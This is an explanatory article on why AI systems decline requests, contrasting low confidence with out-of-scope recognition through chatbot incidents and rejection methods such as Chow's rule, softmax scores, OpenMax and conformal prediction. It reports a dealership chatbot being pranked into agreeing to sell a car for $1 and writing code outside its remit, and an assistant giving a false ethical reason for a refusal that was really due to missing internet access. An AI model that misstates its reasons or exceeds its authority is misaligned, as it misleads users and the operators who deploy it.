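# Low confidence and out-of-scope recognition as separate grounds for AI refusal

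## Two reasons for declining a request

Researchers use "abstention" for every case in which an AI system withholds an answer. One possible reason is low confidence, meaning a low score for how likely the system's answer is to be correct. Another is that the request falls outside the system's remit, the set of tasks that its operator (usually the company that deploys it) has assigned or permitted. The user may see the same message in both cases, such as "I can't help with that". But a search or a question to the user may turn a doubtful answer into a good one, while more information won't bring a request within the remit. It therefore matters whether a system needs a separate signal for each reason or can use one for both.

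### Two chatbot failures

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could still claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and the reply linked to a page on the same website that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36 and applied in time, but got no refund. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for its chatbot's information. Moffatt won $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

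The question was clearly within the scope of an airline's support chatbot. It is less clear how confident the chatbot was. It answered without hedging, but Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the system, so the decision does not establish whether the chatbot computed a confidence score or even whether it was a language model (a neural network trained to predict text).

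In the other case, from 2023, Chris White, a musician and software engineer, was looking at cars on the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, when he noticed that the chat window ran on ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose assistant. As White explained in Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), he tested how general the bot was by asking the least dealership-like question he could think of. VentureBeat printed his request for a script in the programming language Python to solve the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The bot wrote one. The complaint was about the bot's scope, not the quality of its code. The Autopian's *Chevy Dealer's AI Chatbot Allegedly Sold A New Tahoe For $1* called the task "well outside the brief" of a dealer's chatbot, but also said that ChatGPT does it easily.

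Business Insider reviewed part of the logs and found that the bot had often rejected silly requests and insisted on talking about cars. About a day after the screenshots spread, The Autopian tried bots from the same vendor, Fullpath, at other dealerships and found that they refused every question unrelated to cars. Fullpath had apparently tightened the limits, though the underlying model could presumably still write Python as well as before.

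A second prank on the same bot shows that scope covers actions as well as topics. Another user got it to agree to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe, with a list price of $58,195, for $1. The topic was in scope because the dealer sells cars, but it is very unlikely that anyone had authorised the bot to settle a price.

Chatbots have continued to answer questions outside their scope. In December 2025 The Information reported that a chatbot for the clothing company Gap had answered questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany, and that one on the website of Glean, an AI search company, had recommended two to three bottles of vodka for a party of around 20 people. The vodka estimate is reasonable enough, but Glean didn't put the chatbot there to answer such questions.

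If we treat confidence and remit as separate questions, four situations result:

| | High confidence in the answer | Low confidence in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the remit** | Answer. | Hold the answer back or qualify it, and try to remove the doubt: look the matter up, ask the user, or pass the request to a human. |
| **Outside the remit** | Decline, say that this assistant does not handle such tasks, and suggest where to go. | Decline on the same ground. A search for a better answer would be wasted. |

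White's script belongs at the lower left of the table. Moffatt's question belongs in the upper row, but nobody can now determine which column. If the chatbot's confidence was low, it should have checked the page it was already linking to. If its confidence was high, answering was correct according to the table, but the answer would still have been wrong, and only a better confidence score or better information would have helped. The two failures need different safeguards, because a filter for off-topic requests would have let the bereavement answer through, and a rule against doubtful answers would probably have let the Python script through.

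In the lower right cell, the assistant would decline on either ground, but the reason it gives affects what the user does next. Someone who reads "I'm not sure" will add detail and try again in vain. The table also depends on the assistant knowing what is out of scope, and in practice it may be unsure.

### What "out of scope" can mean

People call a request "out of scope" in at least three senses. The input may be out-of-distribution, meaning it comes from a different source than the training data. The system may lack the abilities or connected tools the task requires. Or the task may be one the operator didn't assign. The abbreviation OOD is also ambiguous. It usually stands for out-of-distribution, but *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) uses it for "out-of-domain" queries, including harmless ones, that an operator's standing instructions exclude.

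A request to the dealer's assistant can fail in one of these senses but not the others. Suppose a customer pastes in a fault log from a car launched after the model was trained, along with the manual's key to the codes. The codes are unfamiliar because they were not in the training data, but the assistant can look them up in the key, and a question about cars is within its remit. If a customer asks for a service appointment on Tuesday, the request is familiar and within the remit, since Fullpath's chief executive named it as typical, but an assistant with no connection to the workshop's calendar cannot carry it out. White's request fails only in the remaining sense, because Python scripts are common in training data and the model could write one, but the dealer did not want to offer them.

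AI systems do confuse these two grounds. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) sorts 450 labelled conversations by the capability at issue and counts how often the assistant stated outright that it could not do something. It did so in 62.9% of the conversations about output other than text, such as images, but in only 25.3% of those about internet access. The researchers suggest that a text-only system can easily pretend to have checked a link but cannot easily fake a picture. In one conversation the model refused to scrape a website because scraping "is unethical and against the policies of OpenAI", when the actual obstacle was that it had no internet access. A user who believed this would give up, when they could have asked for the script and run it themselves. *RefusalBench* (2025) scores whether a model detects the need to refuse separately from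 whether it identifies the reason, and many of the tested models were good at only one of these.

Unanswerable questions and safety concerns are two more grounds for declining, and both are easy to confuse with low confidence and with out-of-scope requests. An unanswerable question has no correct direct answer, perhaps because its premise is false or information is missing. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, gives the example "What causes the symptoms?", asked without naming any symptoms. The question is worded normally and may fall within a medical assistant's scope, but a more knowledgeable model would be no better able to answer it. In a safety refusal, the system declines because complying would cause harm or break a safety policy. An assistant with a search tool might be fully confident that it has found a stranger's home address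 and still have good reason to withhold it.

Where the remit belongs among these grounds is debatable. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) sorts refusals into 16 categories on two main branches. The "cannot" branch includes missing input or output channels, missing skills, invalid premises and missing information. The "should not" branch includes legal and privacy concerns, and a category called "chain of command" for requests prohibited by the developer's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's messages). This scheme therefore groups the remit with safety rather than ability.

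Both reasons can apply to the same request, as when a user asks a text-only model for a sexually explicit image. Because of such overlaps, von Recum and colleagues gave up on mutually exclusive categories. They also left "chain of command" out of their annotated data, because most public training sets contained no system prompts and because a developer could in principle prohibit any instruction, so the category had no natural limits from which to generate examples. If an operator may exclude anything, no fixed collection of excluded requests can teach a system what is out of scope in general.

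### Confidence, coverage and AUROC

Wen and colleagues describe methods that derive a confidence score from the probabilities a model assigns to its own words, methods that ask the model to state its confidence, and methods that sample several answers and check whether they agree. They warn that the probabilities and the stated confidence may not be well calibrated. A score is calibrated if it matches the actual success rate, so that about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are correct.

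The designer turns a score into a decision by picking a threshold, and the system abstains whenever the score falls below it. Suppose a car dealer's assistant drafts answers to five questions about cars, with scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30, and the drafts scored 0.70 and 0.30 are wrong. With no threshold, the assistant answers all five questions and gets three right. With a threshold of 0.50, it answers four and gets three right. Its coverage, the share of questions it answers, is then 80%, and its accuracy on those is 75%. With a threshold of 0.75, it answers only two, both correctly, so its accuracy is 100% but its coverage is 40%. The choice of threshold depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with a missing one.

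AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates two groups without fixing a threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other, with ties counting as half. The example has three correct drafts and two wrong ones, which makes six pairs. The correct draft scores higher in five of them. In the sixth, the correct draft scores 0.60 and the wrong one 0.70. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so halving every score would leave it unchanged, although a threshold of 0.50 would then block every answer.

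An AUROC measures how well a score separates two particular groups. Suppose the same assistant also receives two requests that have nothing to do with cars, and gives its drafts for them confidence scores of 0.90 and 0.40. We can compare each of the five car questions with each of these two requests. The car question scores higher in five of the ten pairs, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. A score that is fairly good at finding wrong answers can therefore be useless for finding out-of-scope requests. Experiments would have to show whether real scores behave like these invented ones.

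Some experiments examine a model's hidden states, the vectors of numbers that a neural network computes at each layer as it processes an input. Researchers test whether a simple classifier can use these vectors to detect a property of the input, such as whether a question is answerable, or they look for a direction in the space of hidden states along which two kinds of input differ on average.

### A framework with three perspectives

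Wen and colleagues sort the reasons for abstention under three headings: the query, the model and human values. They attach a score between 0 and 1 to each. For a query *x* and a draft response *y*, the score *a*(*x*) measures how far the query can be answered at all, and *c*(*x*, *y*) is the model's confidence in the response. The score *h* measures agreement with human values, first for the query alone and then for the query and response together. A refusal function *r*(*x*, *y*) combines them:

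- *r* = 1, full abstention, if any of the scores is 0;
- *r* = 0, a plain answer, if all of them are 1;
- otherwise *r* = *M*(*a*, *c*, *h*), where *M* is a rule that the designer chooses, such as a weighted average or a set of thresholds.

The survey scores answerability and human values separately from model confidence because they are hard to express in terms of confidence. Unfamiliar inputs get no score of their own and count only to the extent that they lower one of these three.

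The framework handles an assigned remit badly. White's request for a fluid-flow script was answerable and harmless, and the model could probably meet it with high confidence. All three scores therefore come out near 1, and under the framework the model should answer. A different choice of *M* would not help. If a question about a brake light received the same three scores, *M* would have to return the same result for both requests, although the dealer wants the brake light question answered and the script request declined.

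If *x* includes the system prompt, we could redefine one of the scores to take the operator's instructions into account. The obvious candidate is *h*, which Wen and colleagues propose to measure by human annotation or with a model of human preferences. But annotators who judged the script on ethics and safety would approve it. It seems cleaner to add a fourth score that depends explicitly on the operator's instructions. The definitions of von Recum and colleagues allow this, because they treat an assistant as a function of both the system prompt and the user's messages.

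### Four positions

Researchers and engineers relate doubt to scope in four main ways. Some hold that one good confidence score is enough, because a system that rejects whatever it is likely to get wrong, as Chow's rule for classifiers prescribes, will reject strange inputs along with hard ones. Work on open-set recognition, where an input may belong to none of the classes a system has learned, supports measuring doubt and unfamiliarity separately, because a classifier can be confident about something unlike anything in its training data. Others divide uncertainty into an aleatoric part, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the input, and an epistemic part, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge and might therefore mark the limits of its competence. Finally, some work on assistants with an assigned purpose treats scope as a rule set by the operator, which the system must consult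 even when a request is familiar and it could answer well.

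## The view that one confidence score is enough

People who hold that one confidence score is enough argue that abstention is meant to keep wrong answers from reaching the user. A wrong answer misleads the user whether the input was ambiguous or belonged to no category the model knows. If a score ranks inputs by their risk of error, a single threshold will block the riskiest ones, whatever the cause of the risk. A separate filter for unfamiliar inputs could even do harm by blocking correct answers, since systems often handle such inputs correctly.

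### Chow's rule

Chi-Keung Chow, who worked on character recognition, gave this argument a mathematical form in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Suppose that a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1 and a rejection costs *d*, which lies between 0 and 1. For a given input, let *p* be the probability that the most likely class is the right one. If the system answers with that class, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of answering is also 1 − *p*. Rejecting costs *d* for certain. Answering is therefore at least as cheap whenever 1 − *p* ≤ *d*, which gives Chow's rule:

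- answer if *p* ≥ 1 − *d*;
- otherwise reject.

The rule picks the cheaper option for every single input, so no other rule can have a lower average cost.

With *d* = 0.2, the penalty for a rejection is a fifth of the penalty for an error, and the system answers only when *p* is at least 0.8. It only has to determine whether *p* reaches that threshold, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

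The five drafts from the car dealer's assistant had scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30, and the third and fifth were wrong. With a threshold of 0.80, the assistant gives two correct answers and rejects three questions, for a total penalty of 0.6. With a threshold of 0.50, it gives three correct answers and one wrong answer and rejects one question, for a total penalty of 1.2. If it answers every question, the total penalty is 2.

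Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rate. Suppose the designer raises *d* from 0.20 to 0.21. The threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.79, and each newly accepted input has a 20% to 21% chance of being wrong. If the share of rejected inputs drops by two percentage points, the share of inputs that get a wrong answer must rise by about 0.4 points. The designer can add up such steps from *d* = 0 to get the whole error rate without checking any answers.

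The rule needs no special treatment for unfamiliar inputs. If a photograph shows something outside the known classes, every available label is wrong, so the true probability of a correct answer is zero and the rule rejects the photograph at any *d* below 1.

Real classifiers do not know these true probabilities. A neural classifier computes a raw number for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits *z* into positive numbers that sum to 1:

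*p*(class *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The largest of these numbers, the softmax score, is the usual confidence score.

Softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. It converts logits of 12, 11 and 10 into the same probabilities, because it keeps only the differences between logits. The probabilities must also sum to 1 over the known classes, which leaves none for "none of these".

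*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) adds that good estimates are especially hard to get from deep neural networks. The case for a single score therefore depends on how well real classifiers' scores rank inputs by risk, which only experiments can settle.

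### One test for every kind of failure

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) give the most forceful modern defence of a single task in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They observed that four research fields all aimed to catch a classifier's mistakes but tested their methods differently. Some tested how well a method separated right answers from wrong ones, while others tested how well it separated familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Jaeger and colleagues proposed one task for all four fields. The system outputs "filter" instead of the classifier's label when the confidence score is too low, and the score is judged only by how well it separates correct labels from incorrect ones.

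Jaeger and colleagues particularly object to testing detectors against an "outlier" label. Their example is a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears and receives a picture of an ape from a breed missing from its training data. People could disagree about whether this picture is an outlier, but if the classifier calls it an ape, the answer is correct and there is no reason to withhold it. Under the usual test, a detector also scores well for keeping a familiar picture even if the classifier gets it wrong. Jaeger and colleagues accept the outlier label for problems such as anomaly detection, where there may be no classification task. Their objection applies to researchers who say they want to catch a classifier's errors but then measure something else.

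Their main measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. It is the error rate among the answered inputs, averaged over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. In the car dealer example, the assistant could answer with only its most confident draft, then with its top two, and so on. The error rates are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, which average about 0.197. If both wrong drafts had the lowest scores, the average would be 0.13. Unlike AUROC, AURC also improves when the classifier makes fewer mistakes overall.

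The resulting benchmark, FD-Shifts, uses six main image data sets: wildlife photographs, biomedical images, house numbers, a subset of the large photo collection ImageNet, and two collections of small photographs called CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Besides ordinary test images, it includes three kinds of change:

- new varieties of a known class, like the unfamiliar ape;
- 15 types of image corruption at five strengths;
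- entirely new classes, some related to the training classes and some from a different context, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles.

When Jaeger and colleagues tested how well a score detected images from new classes, they excluded the classifier's mistakes on familiar images so that these would not obscure the result.

No specialised method beat the softmax score across this range. Either the plain softmax score or a version averaged over 50 randomised runs of the network gave the best or nearly best result on ordinary test images, new varieties and corruptions. The Mahalanobis distance, one of the specialised methods, measures how far an input lies from the training classes in the network's internal features. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on new varieties, the plain softmax score did better, with an AURC of 0.070 compared with 0.158 for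 the Mahalanobis distance.

Entirely new classes were the exception. When the same type of network was trained on only some of the digits in the house-number data and tested on the others, the Mahalanobis distance did better, at 0.124 against 0.147. Methods designed for unfamiliar inputs also did best on classes from a different context. The benchmark therefore supports the softmax score for most kinds of failure, but that support is weakest for the kind most like an out-of-scope request.

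Part of the softmax score's poor reputation came from rounding. Very confident predictions can all round to exactly 1, so the score can no longer rank them. On CIFAR-10, one network's AUROC for separating right from wrong answers rose from 0.859 to 0.949 when the numbers were stored at 64-bit instead of the standard 32-bit precision.

The ranking of methods also depends on the measure. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024), Traub, Bungert and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the one behind FD-Shifts, showed that AURC gives too much weight to a few very confident errors. On CIFAR-10, several of these were ambiguous or mislabelled pictures. Their replacement for AURC measures the wrong answers that get through as a share of all inputs, including rejected ones. Using it changed the top three of 13 scores on five of the six data sets. Small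 differences between methods in the original results therefore deserve little weight.

### Accuracy and "none of the above"

New classes might still not be a problem if better classifiers are also better at detecting them. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Open-Set Recognition* by training networks on some of a data set's classes and holding back the rest. They compared each network's accuracy on the known classes with its AUROC for separating known classes from unknown ones.

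On the standard small benchmarks, the correlation between accuracy on known classes and detection of unknown ones was 0.95, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship. Across a range of network designs trained on ImageNet, it was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for more distant ones. Among ResNets, one family of networks, it rose to 0.99 and 1.00. The vision transformer did better than its accuracy predicted, but it had already been trained on some of the "unknown" classes at an earlier stage.

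Vaze and colleagues offered an explanation based on calibration. Common training methods would produce perfectly calibrated probabilities with infinite data, so a network that generalises better should also be better calibrated. Low confidence from a better-calibrated network is a more reliable sign of a problem, such as an input from an unknown class.

They also improved the training, for example with longer runs and more varied images. On a benchmark with 20 known and 180 unknown classes, the AUROC of the softmax score rose from 0.577 to 0.827. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the scoring method stayed the same and only the classifier improved. Using the largest logit instead of the softmax score raised the AUROC slightly, to 0.830, and gave bigger gains on some other benchmarks. This is probably because softmax discards the overall size of the logits, which tends to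 be smaller for unknown classes.

These results show that the same training can improve both skills, but not that the same score is best for both. The success of the largest logit suggests that different scores may be best. A correlation across networks also reveals little about how one network ranks its own wrong answers against unknown classes.

### What later comparisons found

The softmax score has performed well at catching errors on known classes. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, compared 20 scores on five ImageNet networks under 77 kinds of image change, none of which introduced new classes. On their main network, the softmax score separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.854, while the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.423, worse than chance. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) likewise concludes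 from earlier evaluations that elaborate alternatives rarely do better at this task, although it cites a medical benchmark in which no score was always best.

Shin and Kim found a small improvement when they combined the softmax score with a measure of how unusual an input looks for its predicted class. The combination matched or beat softmax alone in 382 of 385 comparisons, but on the main network it raised the average AUROC by less than 0.001. The gain was larger, from 0.832 to 0.841, on a network whose softmax score was weaker. A defender of the single score can accept this result, since several measurements can go into one number with one threshold.

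Results on unknown classes are less favourable. In *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) trained a network to tell dog breeds apart, then showed it devices, vehicles and food. They set the threshold to let through 1% of these unknown images. At that threshold, the system correctly labelled only 31.9% of the dog images using the softmax score, 50.3% using the largest logit, and 55.4% using OpenMax, a method that estimates an extra "unknown" class. Without any rejection, the network labelled 67.8% correctly. Training it to spread its probabilities evenly across the breeds when shown other animals raised the softmax result to 40.8%, so part of the problem was the training, not the score.

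A softmax score is even less reliable for recognising unknown classes when the classifier is weak. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) reports on a model that identifies types of epileptic seizure from brain recordings, with an accuracy of only 0.55 to 0.74 on known types. Its softmax score separated known from unknown types with an AUROC of 0.55, barely above chance. The energy score, which combines all the logits without normalising them, reached 0.64.

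But greater accuracy does not always improve detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) found a nearly linear relationship between accuracy and detection for weak and middling ImageNet models, but much more variation from about 75% accuracy upwards. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) examined this range more closely by testing 21 detection methods on 56 networks of the same design and size, each trained differently, using eight sets of unfamiliar images. Detection improved with accuracy up to the standard network's 76.2% (rank correlation 0.38), then declined slightly as accuracy rose further (−0.08). Some modern training methods raise accuracy but make familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more inside the network. This may be why the study did not reproduce the near-perfect correlation found within the ResNet family,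 whose members differ mainly in size.

They also split the familiar images into those the network labelled correctly and those it got wrong. The table gives the average AUROC of three scores for each pair of groups. The nearest-neighbour score measures the distance to similar training images, and GRAM uses statistics from many layers of the network.

| Score | Right answers against wrong answers | Right answers against unfamiliar images | Wrong answers against unfamiliar images |
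|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| GRAM | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A system that should reject both the network's mistakes and unfamiliar images needs high values in the first two columns, where softmax is the best of the three detectors. Softmax is commonly read as the weakest because it confuses mistakes with unfamiliar images, but such a system doesn't need to tell them apart. GRAM recognises unfamiliar images well but is no better than chance at finding wrong answers. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, also found softmax to be a strong single score on mixed test sets, with a second score helping mainly on inputs far from the training data.

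### Where the argument stops working

In all these experiments, any answer to an input from an unknown class is wrong, because the right label is not on the list. A sufficiently good estimate of the risk of error therefore covers both out-of-scope inputs and likely mistakes on known classes. The shortcomings of softmax on unknown classes are then a reason to build a better score, and do not refute the view that one score is enough.

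The principle fails when a system can answer correctly but isn't authorised to answer. Suppose a hospital authorises a classifier to read X-rays of adults only, and someone submits a child's X-ray. The classifier may label it correctly and with justified confidence. This would count as a success under Jaeger and colleagues' failure label, but the hospital would still want the system to decline. The Python script from the Chevrolet dealer's chatbot is a similar case, and improving the chatbot's confidence score would only make it more likely to write the script.

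A defender of the single score could count any answer outside the remit as an error. Chow's derivation still works if *p* becomes the probability that an answer is both correct and permitted, and one threshold on this new *p* minimizes the expected loss from answering or declining. But the new *p* is not confidence in the usual sense, because the system must also estimate whether the request is permitted, and the correctness of past answers can't provide that estimate. The single score would therefore contain a second signal. A theorem on streams of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, which is part of the case for separate measurement, also builds the best rejection rule from two quantities.

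Even a perfect combined score is not enough once the system can do more than answer or decline. Suppose the dealer's assistant receives a question about a brake light, which is certainly within its remit, but its draft answer has only a 0.55 chance of being correct. It also receives a request for a loan-repayment spreadsheet, which it can certainly produce, but there is only a 0.55 chance that the request is permitted. Both get a combined score of 0.55, and with *d* = 0.2 the assistant should answer neither as things stand.

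Suppose the assistant can also search the car manuals, which adds a loss of 0.05 and raises the chance of a correct brake-light answer to 0.95. Searching and then answering has an expected loss of 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10, compared with 0.20 for declining. For the spreadsheet, the search doesn't affect permission, so the assistant would still have to decline, for a total loss of 0.25. The best action differs between two requests with identical scores, and the assistant can choose correctly only if it tracks the two probabilities separately.

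## The view that doubt and unfamiliarity must be measured separately

A classifier can assign high confidence to an input unlike anything in its training data. Suppose a network trained to distinguish cars, vans and trucks receives a photograph of a dog. If the logits are 8, 1 and 1, softmax gives "car" a probability of exp(8) / (exp(8) + exp(1) + exp(1)), or about 0.998. The three probabilities must sum to 1, so a value near 1 means only that "car" fits much better than "van" or "truck", and all three may fit badly. A photograph of a car could produce the same logits, and no threshold on the softmax score would then separate the two photographs.

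On this view, a system needs one number for its doubt about which known label is right and another for how much the input differs from the training data.

### From distance rejection to OpenMax

In 1993 Dubuisson and Masson added a second ground for rejection to Chow's rule, for problems in which the designer does not know all the classes in advance. Their system also estimates how dense the training data are near an input, and rejects the input if the density is too low. They called this distance rejection.

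Chow's rule and distance rejection can disagree about the same input. Suppose a single measurement separates two equally common classes, and its values follow a bell curve centred on 0 for one class and on 4 for the other, both with a standard deviation of 1. An input at 2 is equally likely to belong to either class, so Chow's rule rejects it whenever it requires a probability above 0.5, although values near 2 are not especially rare. An input at 12 is eight standard deviations from the centre of the nearer class, where familiar data almost never fall, so distance rejection refuses it. Chow's rule accepts it, because the other class is even further away and the nearer one therefore gets a probability of almost 1.

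Scheirer and colleagues turned the problem into a training objective in the 2013 paper that formalised open-set recognition. They called the region far from all training examples "open space". A classifier's open-space risk is the fraction of a class's assigned region that lies in open space. An ordinary linear classifier assigns everything on one side of a plane to a class, however far away, so its open-space risk is close to the maximum. Scheirer and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of this risk and the error on training data. Their classifier used two parallel planes and assigned only the slab between them to the class.

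OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult published in 2016, applied the idea to deep networks. It averages the logits of the correctly classified training images in each class. For a new input, it measures the distance to these averages and compares it with the largest distances among the training images. The more extreme the distance, the more OpenMax moves from the logits of the leading classes to an extra "unknown" class. If it moved 90% of the dog's "car" logit and left the others alone, the logits would become 0.8, 1 and 1 for the vehicles and 7.2 for "unknown". Softmax would then give "unknown" a probability of about 0.99.

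This helps only if the dog's logits are unusual for a car. If they match those of a typical car, the distance is small and OpenMax leaves them unchanged.

### Ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection

Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) organize their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* around the two grounds. Ambiguity rejection applies when the classifier cannot determine the right label. Known classes may overlap because the measurements leave out something important, or the model may be too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a curved boundary. More training data would not fix either problem. Novelty rejection applies when an input is too unlike the training examples. The training data may have gaps, a sensor may have broken, conditions may have changed since training, or someone may have designed the input to mislead the classifier.

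The survey also distinguishes three ways to connect the part that rejects to the part that predicts:

- A separated rejector filters inputs before the classifier sees them. Engineers can add it to any existing classifier, and it saves the cost of running the classifier on rejected inputs. But it knows nothing about the classifier's mistakes, so designers typically use it only for novelty.
- A dependent rejector reads the classifier's output, such as the softmax score. This allows ambiguity rejection, but the result is only as good as the score.
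- An integrated rejector is part of the classifier, which learns "reject" as one more possible output. Joint training can improve performance, but nobody can then separate the effects of the two parts.

Separate tests matter when a system has to explain its refusals. The system can report that an input is unfamiliar if a filter stops it, or that there is doubt between labels if a later test on the softmax score stops it. A single "reject" output doesn't distinguish these cases.

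Li, Sha and colleagues tested classifiers on mixed sets of familiar and unfamiliar images. Their system accepts an answer only if a familiarity score passes one threshold and a confidence score passes another. Their measure of success, DS-F1, is the best result over all pairs of thresholds. It can never be worse than the result for either score alone, because setting one threshold low enough to pass everything switches that test off. Only the size of the improvement is therefore informative.

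### Two numbers from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can separate the two grounds with a single procedure. The designer first chooses a measure of how strange a labelled example is, such as its distance from the nearest past example with the same label. The system then tries every possible label on the new input. For each label it computes a p-value, which is the share of all examples, including the new one, that are at least as strange as the new input with that label. With 99 past examples, a p-value of 0.02 means only one of them is at least as strange. The system keeps every label whose p-value is above a chosen level ε.

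Unlike softmax probabilities, p-values do not have to sum to 1, so all of them can be low at once. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) applies this to problems with two labels. If exactly one label remains, the system gives it as the answer. The paper treats the result as ambiguity rejection if both labels remain and as novelty rejection if neither does.

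Two numbers describe each input. Credibility is the largest p-value, and conformal "confidence" is 1 minus the second-largest. Confidence is therefore high when the runner-up is implausible, but it does not estimate the chance that the answer is correct.

| p-values of the two labels | "Confidence" | Credibility | Labels kept at ε = 0.05 | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.70 | One | Answer |
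| 0.60 and 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.60 | Both | Ambiguity |
| 0.02 and 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 | None | Unfamiliarity |

The last row has the same problem as the dog among the vehicles. Its "confidence" is 0.99 because the second-best label fits badly, but the best label fits badly too. Only credibility distinguishes this input from the one in the top row.

An empty set is not proof that an input is unfamiliar, however. On familiar data, the procedure guarantees that the prediction set misses the true label at a rate of ε. An empty set always misses it, and a set with both labels never does, so

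ε = P(empty set) + P(one label) × P(that label is wrong).

Suppose a system with ε = 0.05 receives 1,000 familiar inputs and keeps one label for 900 of them, both labels for 70 and none for 30. About 50 of these label sets must miss the true label. The 30 empty sets all miss it, so about 20 of the 900 single answers are wrong, an error rate of about 2.2%. If the classifier never gave a wrong single answer, about 50 inputs would have to produce empty sets. A better classifier can therefore produce more false alarms about novelty at the same ε.

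The guarantee also assumes that the order of old and new examples makes no difference, an assumption that fails when inputs come from another source. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues tested their error formula on three data sets, shuffling each one and splitting it into training and test parts. The experiments included no inputs from other sources, so they did not test how well empty sets detect such inputs.

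Conformal prediction allows a second signal, but the designer must still supply a measure of strangeness that responds to unfamiliarity. If the designer uses 1 minus the softmax probability, the dog with a probability of 0.998 for "car" looks like an ordinary car and gets a high credibility.

### The best rule uses both quantities

If a system has good measures of doubt and unfamiliarity, how should it combine them? Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, derive the best rule for a classifier that receives a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The title stands for selective classification in the presence of out-of-distribution data. Their rule uses two quantities for each input *x*:

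- *r*(*x*), the risk that the classifier's label is wrong if the input is a familiar one;
- *g*(*x*), the likelihood ratio, which is how often the unfamiliar source produces such an input divided by how often the familiar source does.

The designer first chooses tpr_min, the minimum share of familiar inputs that the system must accept. (The abbreviation stands for "true positive rate".) Subject to this minimum, the system should make the following penalty as small as possible:

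(1 − α) × (error rate on accepted familiar inputs) + α × (share of unfamiliar inputs accepted).

The weight α, between 0 and 1, expresses how bad it is to let an unfamiliar input through.

Accepting more familiar inputs than the minimum brings no benefit. The system could drop some of the accepted inputs at random, which would leave the error rate on the remaining familiar ones unchanged and let through no more unfamiliar ones. We can therefore treat tpr_min as a quota to fill as cheaply as possible. For each unit of familiar data at *x*, acceptance adds (1 − α)·*r*(*x*)/tpr_min to the first part of the penalty and α·*g*(*x*) to the second. Multiplying both by tpr_min/(1 − α) does not change which inputs are cheapest, and gives the score

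*s*(*x*) = *r*(*x*) + [α·tpr_min / (1 − α)]·*g*(*x*).

The best selector accepts inputs in order of score, lowest first, until it fills the quota. The score of the last input it accepts is the threshold, and if many inputs share that score, the selector may have to choose among them at random. For α = 1, where only unfamiliar inputs matter, the score is *g*(*x*).

With α = 0.5 and tpr_min = 0.9, the factor in front of *g* is 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.9. With α = 0.1 it falls to 0.1. Three inputs then get these scores:

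| Input | *r* | *g* | Score with α = 0.5 | Score with α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and familiar | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 + 0.09 = 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Ambiguous but familiar | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.45 + 0.09 = 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Clear but unfamiliar | 0.05 | 3 | 0.05 + 2.70 = 2.75 | 0.35 |

When α = 0.5 and the quota sets the threshold at 0.5, the system answers only the clear, familiar input. A rule based on *r* alone could not separate the two clear inputs, which both have a risk of 0.05, and a rule based on *g* alone could not separate the two familiar ones. In the last column, where unfamiliar inputs matter less, the ambiguous input becomes the worst of the three, so no fixed blend of *r* and *g* is right for every application.

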